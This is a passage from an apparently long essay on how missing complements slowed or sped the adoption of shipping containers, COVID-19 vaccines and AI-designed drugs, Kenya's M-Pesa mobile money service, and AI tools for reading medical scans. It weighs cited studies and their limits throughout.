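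The United States and Australia avoided the problem because they had enough domestic coastal trade to justify several ports. The Vietnam War helped open a route across the Pacific. The US military paid enough for the outward voyage to cover the whole round trip, so when McLean's empty ships stopped in Japan on the way home, almost all the revenue from the cargo they picked up was profit.

Rua's records of ports fit a network effect well. Apart from the first adopters, most countries built a container port only after more than 60 per cent of their trading partners, weighted by trade, had one. Containers reached half the countries in her data within 20 years of 1956. In an earlier study, trucks took 35 years to spread that far and freight railways took 79. By 1983 almost 90 per cent of countries had a container port. The pattern doesn't prove that countries built ports because their partners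 had them, since costs were also falling for everyone. But Rua finds that trade with the United States, the largest user of containers, made adoption more likely even after accounting for income.

The table doesn't show that some routes were worth more than others. The New York to Rotterdam route was worth more than most other routes combined would be to a small port. Container use also lagged behind construction, partly because many firms did not have enough goods to fill a box. A wholesaler sending three tons of water pumps from Cleveland to Puerto Rico had to truck them to a warehouse in Newark, where workers packed them with other firms' goods, which other workers later had to separate. VoxEU's *Containers and globalisation* warns that further spending on ports may bring disappointing returns once container use is high, because the firms yet to switch are less productive and ship less.

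### Did containers cause the growth in trade?

World trade grew about sevenfold in real terms between the early 1960s and 1990. To estimate how much containers contributed, Bernhofen and colleagues used data on trade between 157 countries in roughly 500 types of product from 1962 to 1990. They counted a pair of countries as containerised only once both had handled containers at a port or rail terminal, then compared trade growth between these pairs with growth between pairs not yet containerised. They allowed for trade agreements and for anything that affected all of a country's trade in a given period or all trade in a given product.

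Among 22 rich countries, containerisation was associated with a 1,240 per cent increase in trade after 15 years, compared with about 68 per cent for a free-trade agreement. Across all 157 countries, the increase was 900 per cent. In the first five years, the increase was larger in the full sample (271 per cent) than among the rich countries (168 per cent). But trade between rich countries then more than doubled in each of the next two five-year periods, while the increase in the full sample in the last period was only 35 per cent.

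The economists suggest that poorer countries lacked the factories, or the roads and railways inland, to make full use of their new ports. They did not measure inland transport, so this is an interpretation, but the cost of reaching some places makes it believable. *Thinking Out of the Box* (Levinson, 2006) cites a study that put the price of shipping a container from Baltimore to Durban, in South Africa, at $2,500. Hauling it another 215 miles by road to the capital of Lesotho added $7,500.

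The huge percentages are poor estimates of how containers affected total trade, because they give a small flow as much weight as a large one, and the median flow in the data was worth only $78,000. Countries also chose when to build container ports. In the full sample, pairs of countries that were about to containerise already had about 35 per cent more trade growth over the preceding five years than other pairs, so port building was partly a response to trade. The main estimate for rich countries shows no such head start, but some alternative versions show differences before adoption. Bernhofen and colleagues caution against treating these results as proof of cause and effect.

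The economists put more trust in another comparison, between products that would fit in containers and products that would not. German engineers had classified products this way in 1968. If containers caused the growth, trade in the suitable products should have grown faster than trade in the rest once both trading partners had the equipment. It did, but only by about 17 per cent between rich countries and 14 per cent in the full sample. These figures may be too low, since a faster port can help all kinds of cargo. They rise when the economists use later American data to remove products that were hard to classify.

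Tariff cuts favoured the same products, however. Bridgman (2021), in *Why Containerization Didn't Reduce Ocean Shipping Costs, At First*, notes that an international agreement cut tariffs between 1967 and 1972, most of all on manufactured goods, which tend to fit in containers. Bernhofen and colleagues' controls account for only the part of those cuts that was common to all countries. Bridgman also found that freight costs stayed at about the same share of the value of US imports while containers were taking over. The share had fallen earlier, from 10 per cent in 1965, but most of that fall had happened by 1966, too soon for containers to explain it.

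Dockers' compensation helps explain this. At the Port of New York and New Jersey, cargo handled per hour of work rose 136 per cent between 1966 and 1975, which should have cut labour costs per ton by more than half. Adjusted for the price of goods, those costs fell only 14 per cent, because employers were paying for guaranteed incomes and other benefits under the deals that let the cranes operate. Those payments delayed the savings to customers.

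Shippers gained from containers in ways that freight rates don't measure. Containers cut the journey between Europe and Australia from 70 days to 34, and insurance on that route from 24 pence a ton to four. Trade could therefore have grown early on even at unchanged freight rates, though probably by much less than the largest estimates imply. Freight rates fell about a decade after adoption. In the published version of his study, *The delayed impact of containers on U.S. international trade growth* (2024), Bridgman estimates that this fall accounted for 36 per cent of the rise in imports as a share of US output between 1972 and 1987.

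## New medicines: designed in days, tested for months or years

People watching the crane at Newark could see that a shipping container worked, but nobody can tell whether a new medicine works by looking at it. Its designers have to wait for evidence from people who have taken it. The COVID-19 vaccines show how quickly researchers can gather that evidence when money is plentiful and the disease is widespread.

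Moderna, an American biotechnology company, made one of the first two COVID-19 vaccines that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised. The vaccine's active ingredient is messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. The patient's cells use these instructions to make the virus's surface "spike" protein, which the immune system then attacks. Scientists could therefore design the vaccine from the virus's genetic sequence alone. *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines* dates the finished design to 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese authorities shared the sequence. The later dates in the table come from Moderna's president, Stephen Hoge, in *Hearing Before the House Energy and Commerce Committee* (2021).

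| Step | Finished in 2020 | Days | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine, from 11 January | 13 January | 2 | 0.6% |
| Making the first batch for trials | 7 February | 25 | 7.3% |
| Preparing to inject the first volunteer | 16 March | 38 | 11.1% |
| Trials, up to the main result | 30 November | 259 | 75.7% |
| FDA review and emergency authorisation | 18 December | 18 | 5.3% |
| Total | | 342 | 100% |

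By Amdahl's law, instant design would have brought authorisation forward by only two days. Even so, Moderna's vaccine went from its first volunteer to authorisation in nine months, compared with an average of 10.5 years from first trial to approval for new drugs, according to the trade association BIO. This comparison slightly overstates the difference, because emergency authorisation requires less evidence than full approval.

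### How nine months was enough

Moderna had done much of the work before the pandemic. It had studied coronavirus vaccines since 2015 and knew that the spike protein made a good target. It had also spent years developing a fatty coating to protect the mRNA on its way into cells, and had made more than 100 batches of mRNA for human trials in the previous two years. The two-day design figure is therefore a little misleading, because the trials took only about an eighth of the total time since 2015.

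The trials also overlapped. Moderna finished enrolling the 600 volunteers for its second trial on 8 July and began the third, with 30,000 volunteers, later that month. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the US government's audit office, describes other companies doing the same. Officials at one said they would normally spend six months reviewing data from the second phase before starting the third, but this time they took three weeks. At least half of the six companies in the programme began human trials before finishing certain animal studies, relying on earlier results from vaccines of the same type or running the studies alongside the trials. Overlapping the trials was risky because a problem that emerged late in a small trial might already have affected thousands of people in a large one.

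The large trial could end only after enough volunteers had caught COVID-19 in everyday life. Half received the vaccine and half a placebo (a dummy injection). *Practical handling of allergic reactions to COVID-19 vaccines* reports 94.1 per cent efficacy, based on 196 cases. When the two groups are the same size, efficacy is one minus the ratio of cases in the vaccine group to cases in the placebo group, so about 11 of the cases must have been in the vaccine group and 185 in the placebo group. The cases built up in about four months because the virus was spreading so fast. Against a disease one tenth as common, the same trial would have needed roughly ten times as long, or ten times as many volunteers.

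Public money removed a delay that would otherwise have followed the trials. Companies are usually reluctant to pay for large-scale production until they know that their vaccine works. By the end of 2020, the US government had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing COVID-19 vaccines, and it sometimes took on the financial risk of starting production during the trials. Moderna was altering its plants, hiring staff and buying supplies before its large trial began. If a factory costs $500 million and the vaccine has an even chance of failing, building early wastes $250 million on average, which is a lot for a company but very little compared with the cost of a few more weeks of a pandemic.

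Spending more could not shorten some steps. Volunteers needed two injections 28 days apart, and researchers counted cases only from 14 days after the second. The FDA also based its decision on a median of two months' follow-up for side effects, so the dosing and follow-up alone took about three months. The two-month follow-up was a compromise, since an application for a full licence typically includes at least six months of safety data. However, the FDA told GAO that most adverse events appear within six weeks.

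### From authorisation to billions of doses

There was not enough vaccine at first, even though the factories had started early. Companies had released 63.7 million doses to the US government by 31 January 2021, about a third of what they were due to supply by the end of March. One factory was waiting four to twelve weeks for materials that, before the pandemic, had usually arrived within a week. At Moderna, filling vials soon became the bottleneck. Hoge told Congress that the company planned to put up to 15 doses in each vial so the same filling line could handle more vaccine.

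Output then grew quickly. *Momentum of COVID-19 vaccine manufacturing scale up*, a statement from IFPMA, the drug industry's international association, put the world total at 7.5 billion doses in September 2021. By the end of the year it was more than 10.9 billion, according to the Global Commission for Post-Pandemic Policy's *COVID-19 vaccine production, to December 31st 2021*. That was more than one dose per person, so the total number of doses was no longer the main obstacle to giving everyone a first injection.

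Poor countries still had very few COVID-19 vaccines a year after the rollout began. The first person outside a trial was vaccinated on 8 December 2020. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) reports that exactly a year later, 69 per cent of people in high-income countries had received a full course, compared with less than 4 per cent in low-income countries. The World Health Organization had set a target of 40 per cent for every country by the end of 2021. KFF's *A Year of Vaccine Inequity* (2021) warned that the poorest countries would have to speed up vaccination greatly to reach that target even by the end of 2022, which implies a delay of at least a year.

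COVAX, an international scheme for sharing vaccines, had planned to deliver 2 billion doses in 2021 but had shipped only 311 million by October, according to *COVID-19 Vaccine Boosters*. Experts cited by the news organisation Devex gave several reasons: rich countries hoarded doses and restricted exports, manufacturers delivered late, donated doses were close to expiry, and some governments were slow to distribute what they received.

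Watson and colleagues used an epidemic model to estimate that COVID-19 vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in their first year. Per person, the vaccines prevented 24 times as many deaths in high-income countries as in low-income ones, but per dose the difference was less than twofold. Most of the gap therefore came from the number of doses people received, as the bottleneck hypothesis predicts. The totals are probably too high because the model assumes that people and governments would have taken no extra precautions without a vaccine.

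Timing mattered as well as quantity. *Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities*, which modelled 20 poorer countries, found that if these countries had received their doses as early as rich countries did, even with no extra doses, between 6 and 50 per cent of deaths would have been prevented, depending on the country.

### Three phases, and few survivors

Most medicines are developed without a pandemic to speed up their trials or a government paying for factories in advance. The table gives the FDA's general description of the three phases of clinical trials, as reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

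| Phase | Participants | Main question | Usual length | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Is it better than the alternative, and safe in larger numbers? | 1 to 4 years | 25–30% |

Multiplying the three shares gives an overall success rate of about 6 per cent. That is close to the 6.7 per cent that Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024) reports for drugs entering phase 1, based on records from 2014 to 2023. At that rate, a company needs about 15 drugs in phase 1 for each one that reaches patients. The split between phases is less certain than the overall rate, since some counts of industry records give a phase 3 pass rate nearer 60 per cent.

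AI has mainly speeded up the work before phase 1. Insilico Medicine, a company that uses AI to find drugs, reports that it now takes 13 months on average to choose a molecule for development, compared with an industry average of 2.5 to 4 years. Take the slower figure of four years and add BIO's 10.5 years from phase 1 to approval, for a total of 14.5. Cutting the four years to 13 months reduces the total to 11.6 years, a speed-up of 1.25. If choosing a molecule took no time at all, the speed-up would still be only 1.38. (The sum leaves out the laboratory and animal tests between choosing the molecule and phase 1, which would make both figures slightly smaller.)

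### Rentosertib

One example is rentosertib, a drug Insilico developed for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which progressively scars the lungs and typically kills patients two to four years after diagnosis. The company used its software to identify the protein TNIK as a target and then to generate molecules to block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that getting from the target to a molecule ready for development took about 18 months.

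The most important evidence so far is a phase 2a trial (an early, small version of phase 2) published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025. According to Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF*, researchers at 22 sites in China randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting the drug. Forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath, rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the 18 patients who took the highest daily dose all at once and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in the 17 on placebo.

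This is encouraging but far from conclusive. The 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data) was 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres for the drug and −116.1 to 75.6 for the placebo. From those ranges, the difference between the groups is roughly 119 millilitres, give or take about 130, so the true difference could be zero. Individual readings were also very noisy, with two patients' readings changing by more than 600 millilitres between screening and the start of treatment. The quality-of-life results were "largely inconclusive", according to AJMC, and the side effects included diarrhoea and liver problems.

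Insilico treated the first patient in its phase 3 trial of rentosertib in September 2026, more than two years after the last patient finished phase 2a. The trial will treat about 320 patients in China for a year. Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, calls the design "surprisingly traditional". The company's chief executive told her that after the molecule is chosen, "you're moving with the speed of traffic". She reports that the company expects results in December 2029 and possible approval in September 2030.

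If the timetable holds, rentosertib will have taken almost 11 years from target to approval, with AI-assisted design taking about a seventh of that time. But little of the remaining time is biologically fixed. Of the four years from the first patient in phase 3 to approval, recruiting patients will take 26 months, treating the last of them will take 12 months, and the analysis, application and review will take another ten. Capacity limits recruitment, so a company using twice as many hospitals might cut it to about 13 months, if enough patients were willing to join.

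### Are the trials a needless delay?

Critics of drug regulation can point out that the Moderna vaccine of December 2020 was the same one that scientists had designed in January, and that people died while it was in trials. Some argued at the time for "challenge" trials, in which researchers deliberately expose volunteers to the virus instead of waiting for them to catch it. Similarly, if rentosertib works, many people who have the disease today will die before they can get it. Critics add that regulators are blamed for approving a harmful drug but rarely for delaying a good one, so they tend to be too cautious.

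Watson and colleagues' estimate of 19.8 million lives saved in a year averages about 54,000 a day. Because doses were scarce in early 2021, authorisation a month earlier would have saved far fewer people than that for each day gained, unless the factories had also been ready a month earlier.

The main argument for trials is that nobody knew in January that the vaccine worked. Looking back only at the successes leaves out the 14 of every 15 drugs that did not succeed, many of which also looked promising. Two other drugs for lung scarring show what can go wrong after an encouraging start. In *Pamufetinib (TAS-115) for chronic fibrosing interstitial lung diseases with a progressive phenotype*, patients on the higher dose kept their lung capacity steadier than the control group until week 10, but by week 26 they had lost about 158 millilitres, compared with the control group's 64. A 12-week trial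 like rentosertib's could have missed this. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that the drug bexotegrast slowed the loss of lung capacity in a 12-week trial. Its maker later stopped a larger trial after a safety review, according to Fierce Biotech's *Pliant discontinues late-stage lung disease trial for lead asset after safety review*.

Trials can miss rare side effects, however. After authorisation, US health officials recorded about 11 severe allergic reactions per million doses of the other early mRNA vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech. At that rate, there would be about a third of a case on average in a trial that gave 15,000 people two doses each. Doctors could discover a risk this rare only by monitoring people after mass vaccination began, so a longer trial of the same size would hardly have helped.

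The time a trial takes is easiest to justify when it produces knowledge, as when researchers follow patients for a year. Months spent recruiting at too few hospitals or waiting between phases are much harder to justify. Developers of the pandemic vaccines cut much of this delay while still completing all three phases. Doing so is expensive, though, and few companies would pay for factories and a 30,000-person trial for a drug that will probably fail.

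It is debatable whether Moderna's trials count as a bottleneck, because they partly tested whether the capability existed. Until late 2020 the company had a design but had not shown that it could protect anyone. The shortage of doses that followed is a clearer case of a missing complement, since by then the trials had shown that the vaccine worked.

### Could AI improve the odds?

A more effective drug can shorten its own trial. The number of patients needed to detect an effect falls roughly with the square of its size, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. If rentosertib's phase 3 needed 80 patients instead of 320, recruitment at the planned pace would take less than seven months. But if half of those 80 took the drug, the trial would have about a two-in-three chance of missing a side effect that affects one patient in 100.

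AI might also find early signs that a drug is working. In the rentosertib trial, blood levels of one protein linked to scarring fell more in patients whose lungs improved. If larger trials confirmed that pattern, researchers might not need to follow every patient for a year. Seventy-one patients are far too few to establish it, and the pamufetinib result is another reason to be careful with early signs.

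Raising the success rate could matter more than saving time. If AI doubled the share of drugs that pass phase 2 and nothing else changed, companies would need only seven or eight drugs in phase 1 for each approval instead of 15. The evidence so far is mostly from phase 1. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that AI drugs have tended to do better than traditional ones in phase 1, but that the advantage may not last into later trials. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, and even if every AI-designed drug passed it, the overall success rate would rise only from 6.7 to about 9.6 per cent. Some AI drugs have also failed, including one from Verge Genomics for the nerve disease ALS, which did not get beyond an early trial.

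As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, and the agency expects to decide on it in early 2027. In its two main phase 3 trials, about 70 per cent of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 per cent on placebo. People disagree about whether it counts as an AI drug. Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, and the company's head of research would not call it the first AI-approved drug, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

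Nimbus identified the compound in 2020, and Insilico's software chose rentosertib's target at the end of 2019. Drugs now in late trials therefore reflect the AI of six or seven years ago. Today's much stronger systems may well design better drugs, but nobody can tell whether those drugs work better in patients until they have gone through trials.

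## Mobile money in Kenya, from 2007

M-Pesa is a Kenyan service for sending money by text message. The M stands for mobile, and *pesa* is Swahili for money. The phone company Safaricom launched it in March 2007 with its British part-owner, Vodafone, and about 70 per cent of Kenyan adults had an account within four years. M-Pesa had most of what it needed when it started, whereas containers had to wait for ports and new medicines have to wait for trials. It was not a technical advance, and in *M-PESA* (Hughes and Lonie, 2007), an account by two of the people who built it, Nick Hughes calls it "a new application of existing technology".

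### From cash to text message and back

Suppose a worker in Nairobi wants to send 1,900 shillings (about $25, roughly the average transfer in 2008) to her mother in a distant village. She gives the cash to an agent, usually a shopkeeper, who uses a phone to transfer the same amount of "e-money" to her M-Pesa account. She then chooses "send money" from a menu on her own phone, and a text message moves the balance to her mother. Her mother transfers it to a nearby agent in exchange for cash.

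Agents have to pay money into a bank account before they get e-money to sell. Safaricom keeps these funds in trust at commercial banks, so real money always backs the balances on people's phones. Agents in Nairobi tend to run out of e-money and those in villages tend to run out of cash, and both must go to a bank to exchange one for the other. In a 2010 survey of nearly 7,700 agents, 31 per cent ran out of e-money at least once a fortnight and 16 per cent ran out of cash.

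*Risk Sharing and Transactions Costs* (Jack and Suri, 2014) reports that M-Pesa deposits were free, a transfer cost 30 shillings and a withdrawal cost 1 to 2 per cent. If a worker sent her mother about 1,900 shillings, the two would therefore pay 49 to 68 shillings in fees between them. Before M-Pesa, most families carried the money themselves or gave it to a friend or a bus driver, and thieves took some of it. The average transfer travelled about 200 kilometres, and the bus fare for that distance was at least 400 shillings each way.

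### What Kenya already had

M-Pesa worked on even the cheapest phones, and phones were spreading much faster than bank accounts. In 2006 about 30 per cent of Kenyans had a mobile phone and 19 per cent had a bank account, according to *Enabling mobile money transfer* (2010), a case study the Alliance for Financial Inclusion produced with Kenya's central bank. By late 2008, 69 per cent of the households that Jack and Suri surveyed owned a phone, although their sample over-represented urban households.

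Safaricom also had several hundred dealers who sold airtime (prepaid calling credit). They already took cash from customers and turned it into a balance on a phone, so becoming an agent required little change. Hughes and Lonie considered giving agents card terminals, but decided that shops in poor and remote areas could never afford them and used phones costing about $40 instead. Grocers, petrol stations and tailors later became agents.

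A third advantage was Safaricom's size, with 78 per cent of the country's mobile customers in 2010. If a service works only between customers of the same company, a company with 78 per cent of the market can connect 61 per cent of all pairs of phone users (0.78 × 0.78), while a rival with 15 per cent can connect about 2 per cent. M-Pesa customers could also send money to phones on other networks, at a higher price, so the real gap was smaller.

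The last complement M-Pesa needed was permission from the central bank, which Safaricom approached in August 2006. The bank's lawyers concluded that M-Pesa was not banking, because Safaricom would not lend out customers' money or pay interest on it. In February 2007 the central bank sent a short "letter of no objection", which set basic conditions such as record-keeping and safeguards against fraud and money laundering. It had drafted a law on payment systems, but by late 2008 the bill had not entered Parliament. Banks complained, with some justification, that Safaricom was doing their work without their regulatory burden. The rules still prohibited banks from using shopkeepers as agents, so some of M-Pesa's early growth was due to restrictions on its competitors.

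Even with all this in place, the builders needed time to find the right product, a delay that had little to do with infrastructure. Hughes began the project in 2003 with a British government grant of nearly £1 million, which Vodafone matched. The first version was for repaying small loans. Its pilot was planned for several months but took almost two years, and it proved hard to fit with the lender's systems. The team then turned to sending money home, which Kenyans in cities already did all the time.

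After the launch, growth was very fast.

| Date | Registered customers | Agents | Customers per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2007 | 175,000 | 577 | about 300 |
| September 2008 | 4 million | 4,230 | about 950 |
| April 2011 | 14 million | 28,000 | about 500 |

Agents were therefore scarce for a while, but a new one needed only a phone, a shop and some money to start with. Over roughly the same period, from 2008 to 2010, bank branches rose from 887 to 1,063. Registrations overstate regular use. *Enabling Mobile Money Policies in Kenya* (Di Castri, Gidvani and Muthiora, 2014) counted 12.5 million people who had used any Kenyan mobile money service in the previous 30 days. Still, about a decade after the launch, somebody in 96 per cent of households used mobile money, according to Suri and Jack, in *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money*. Chatbots later spread quickly among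 consumers because people could likewise use them on devices they already owned.

### Help after an illness or a bad harvest

M-Pesa spread quickly and soon had a measurable effect on how households coped with setbacks. Jack and Suri interviewed 2,282 households in late 2008 and again about a year later. Between the two rounds, the share using M-Pesa rose from 43 to 70 per cent. In each round, at least half the households had suffered an unexpected setback, such as an illness or a failed harvest, in the previous six months. After a setback, consumption per person fell by about 7 per cent in households without M-Pesa, or roughly $70 a year at the 2008 average, but did not measurably fall in households with it.

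The difference came at least partly from friends and relatives. After a setback, M-Pesa users were about 13 percentage points more likely to receive money, and they received it from more people.

M-Pesa users were also richer and better educated, and might have coped better with setbacks anyway. The economists therefore compared each household with itself over time and controlled for the effects of education, occupation, bank accounts and phone ownership on how well it coped. They also repeated the comparison using distance to agents instead of use of M-Pesa. Safaricom had far more applications from would-be agents than it could process, so which places got agents early was close to chance. Households far from an agent cut their consumption after a setback, much as non-users did. In data from before M-Pesa existed, areas that would later gain many agents had coped no better than the rest.

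Alinaghi (2019), in *Risk sharing and transaction costs*, repeated the analysis, first with the original code and then with independently written code. Alinaghi reproduced the main findings with minor differences, but could not check a few tables because the data were unavailable.

### The poverty estimate

In 2016 Suri and Jack made a much larger claim in the journal *Science*: M-Pesa had lifted 194,000 households, or 2 per cent of the total, out of extreme poverty. (The article also says that Kenya has 5 million households, which would make it nearly 4 per cent, so one of these figures must be wrong.)

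Suri and Jack again used the early spread of agents, comparing the number that had opened within a kilometre of each household between 2008 and 2010 with the household's consumption and poverty in 2014. Each additional agent was associated with 1.2 per cent higher consumption per person and a fall of 0.7 percentage points in the share living on less than $1.25 a day. The effects were larger for households headed by women. Among these, households that gained six agents consumed about 18.5 per cent more per person than those that gained none. Suri and Jack also estimate that mobile money led 185,000 women to take up business or retail as their main occupation.

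However, the economists found no overall effect on how much each household's consumption had *changed* since 2008. With more agents, consumption grew faster in households headed by women and, if anything, more slowly in households headed by men. The consultant Paul Gubbins, in *A close look at the long-term impacts of mobile money study* (2017), suggests that the service may have redistributed money from men's households to women's. That could still reduce poverty, but it would not make the country richer.

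Gubbins admires the study but thinks it overreaches. The survey left out the poorest parts of the north, and 64.5 per cent of its original households were urban, more than double the national share. Outside Nairobi, which the economists dropped after 2011, 35 per cent of households had left the survey by 2014. The results for consumption and poverty held up when the economists checked for the effect of these losses. Gubbins also found in their supplementary tables that the growth of agents was correlated with the use of bank accounts in 2008, so that growth may not have been quite as random as the method requires.

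Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere, in *Is fin-tech the new panacea for poverty alleviation and local development?*, reject the findings. They say the study has no control group. This is overstated, because households that gained few agents nearby served as the comparison. They also object that it ignores business failures, and cite a survey in which 46 per cent of small Kenyan firms closed within a year. But a failed shop would normally reduce its owner's household consumption, which the study measured.

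The objection about displacement is much stronger. Suppose a woman opens a shop and earns 100 shillings a day, all of it from customers who used to buy from a trader across town. Her household is 100 shillings better off and the trader's is 100 worse off. Comparing the two households gives an estimated gain of 200 shillings, although the town as a whole has gained nothing. Applying such an estimate to the whole country would exaggerate the fall in poverty. Debt is another fair concern, since M-Pesa made it easy to borrow by phone, and borrowing can raise a household's consumption only until the loan has to be repaid.

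Suri and Jack do not appear to have published a reply to this critique. Jack, Suri and colleagues (2012) had answered an earlier charge, that M-Pesa left the poor behind and even hurt them, by arguing that the data did not support it. The evidence that M-Pesa helped families through bad months is good, but the estimate of 194,000 households is rough and could be much too high.

### The same service in other places

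Kenya had all of its advantages at once, so its success does not show which of them mattered. A rival in the same country provides a partial test. Zain, the second-largest phone company, launched a money transfer service called Sokotele in 2007, and it failed. Sokotele's customers had similar phones and lived under the same central bank, but Zain had far fewer customers. M-Pesa also grew slowly at first in Tanzania, where it started in April 2008. It had only recently passed 100,000 customers there when Mas and Morawczynski (2009) compared the two countries in *Designing Mobile Money Services*. In Kenya it had passed that number within three months.

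Nigeria waited much longer to let phone companies into mobile money. At a workshop in Lagos in January 2010, a director of Kenya's central bank described his country's approach. *Mobile Payments Regulatory Framework Perspectives in Kenya* (Nyaoma, 2010) showed that 55 per cent of Kenyans had phones in 2008 but only 21 per cent had bank accounts. Nigeria also had many people with a phone but no bank account. However, its central bank wanted banks and other financial firms to lead, and did not let phone companies run mobile money services themselves. It waited until 2018 to create a licence, for "payment service banks", that their subsidiaries could hold. In a 2017 World Bank survey, 6 per cent of Nigerian adults had a mobile money account, compared with 73 per cent of Kenyans.

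Nigeria therefore probably lacked permission for phone companies, which already had the customers and the airtime sellers, to offer mobile money. Ezechukwu's *Regulating Innovation for Financial Inclusion* uses Nigeria to argue that regulators' responses often significantly affect whether such services succeed.

The same kind of text-message service spread quickly in Kenya and slowly in Nigeria, so a lack of capability can't explain the difference. A historian who studied only slow technologies couldn't draw this conclusion, because they could always find something that arrived shortly before the effects and call it the bottleneck. The comparison still doesn't isolate a single cause, because Nigeria's phone market was also more divided than Kenya's. Even a phone company with permission to offer the service would have started with a smaller share of customers.

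Not every slow start is due to a missing complement. In South Africa, the mobile banking service WIZZIT attracted only 250,000 customers in more than four years, and the country's two large phone companies later shut down their own mobile money services, although the technology worked. Suri and Jack attribute the closures to high operating costs and to the large number of South Africans who already had bank accounts, and so had less use for mobile money.

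Kenya skipped an older infrastructure and went straight to a newer one, as Japan's small weaving firms did with electric looms. Development economists call this *leapfrogging*. Ndung’u, a former governor of Kenya's central bank, reports that the share of Kenyans with access to formal financial services rose from 26.7 per cent in 2006 to over 75 per cent in 2016. Building enough bank branches to reach that many people would have taken far longer.

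M-Pesa still depended on banks. Commercial banks held the money behind every M-Pesa balance, and agents relied on bank branches to exchange their e-money for cash. As people sent more money to the countryside, some banks had to spend more to supply remote branches with cash for the agents.

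## AI that reads medical scans, 2016 to 2026

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". Radiologists are the doctors who interpret X-rays, CT and MRI scans and mammograms (breast X-rays). Hinton said it was "completely obvious" that within five years AI would do this better than radiologists, but added that "it might be 10 years", according to the longer quotation in The New Republic.

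Ten years later the United States has about 10 per cent more radiologists and still can't find enough. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports 7,469 job postings in May 2026, 1,470 of them open for more than 60 days. Average pay rose 9 per cent in a year to $571,000 in 2025. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects radiology jobs to grow by 5 per cent between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3 per cent for all occupations.

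Hinton has since said that he was talking only about image analysis. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there in 2016, separates Hinton's prediction that AI would read images better from his advice to stop training radiologists. The advice was bad, but it could have been bad even if the prediction had been right, because demand for scans also grew. Radiologists' caseloads rose 25 per cent between 2018 and early 2025. If AI let each radiologist do 20 per cent more work while the number of scans rose by 32 per cent, hospitals would still need 10 per cent more radiologists. The number of jobs is therefore weak evidence of whether AI can read scans, or of what limits its use where it can.

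### One finding at a time

Most radiology tools detect one kind of problem in one kind of scan, whereas a radiologist has to notice anything that might be wrong. Researchers at DAMO Academy, the research arm of Alibaba, built separate tools for cancers of the pancreas, stomach, bowel and oesophagus. For each new disease they had to collect cases, label them, train a model and test it, which took at least two or three years. One engineer wondered whether they would finish in a lifetime, according to 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026), a Chinese press report. The group later built a general tool that covers 146 abdominal conditions. At the earlier pace, one team would have needed roughly 300 to 440 years to cover that many conditions one at a time.

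Even an accurate tool of this kind can add work. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of brain bleeds and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the scans that don't show one. If 10 scans in 1,000 show a bleed, it flags nine of those and 99 scans without one. The radiologist has to check 108 flags to confirm nine bleeds, and must still read all 1,000 scans for everything else. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that sorting true detections from false ones can slow radiologists down.

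DAMO's general tool, RADAR, published in the journal *Science* in September 2026, avoids much of this problem. It checks abdominal CT scans organ by organ, and was more accurate on average than 23 of 26 radiologists from 14 hospitals. Tools often do worse at a new hospital, where the scanners, settings and patients differ. The usual measure of accuracy here is the AUC, the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a random scan with a condition than to a random scan without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. RADAR's average AUC dropped only slightly, from 0.913 in the developers' own tests to about 0.895 at eight other centres. However, each outside centre had data on only 68 to 136 of the conditions, so the two averages don't cover quite the same conditions.

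When radiologists used RADAR, they caught about 10 per cent more abnormalities and read scans in 30.7 per cent less time. But they also advise other doctors and monitor patients, and some carry out procedures. If reading takes half their time (an assumed share), Amdahl's law implies they would work 1.18 times as fast overall, and even instant reading would only double what they get done. Xiao Wenbo, who heads radiology at the hospital that helped develop RADAR, wants doctors to read each scan on their own before they look at the AI's answer, even though this would take back some of the time saved. Xiao's reason is that junior doctors who write excellent reports with RADAR go back to junior standards without it.

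### General-purpose models

Chatbots and other general-purpose models could in principle read any scan, take account of the patient's history and answer questions, and they have improved very quickly. In September 2025 the best model correctly diagnosed about 30 per cent of the difficult cases in Radiology's Last Exam, a test run by CRASH Lab, a research group at Ashoka University in India. Two months later, CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) reported a score of 51 per cent for Google's new model, compared with 45 per cent for trainees and 83 per cent for qualified radiologists. In the next version of the test, with 200 cases and 16 models, the best models nearly matched the radiologists' accuracy, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*.

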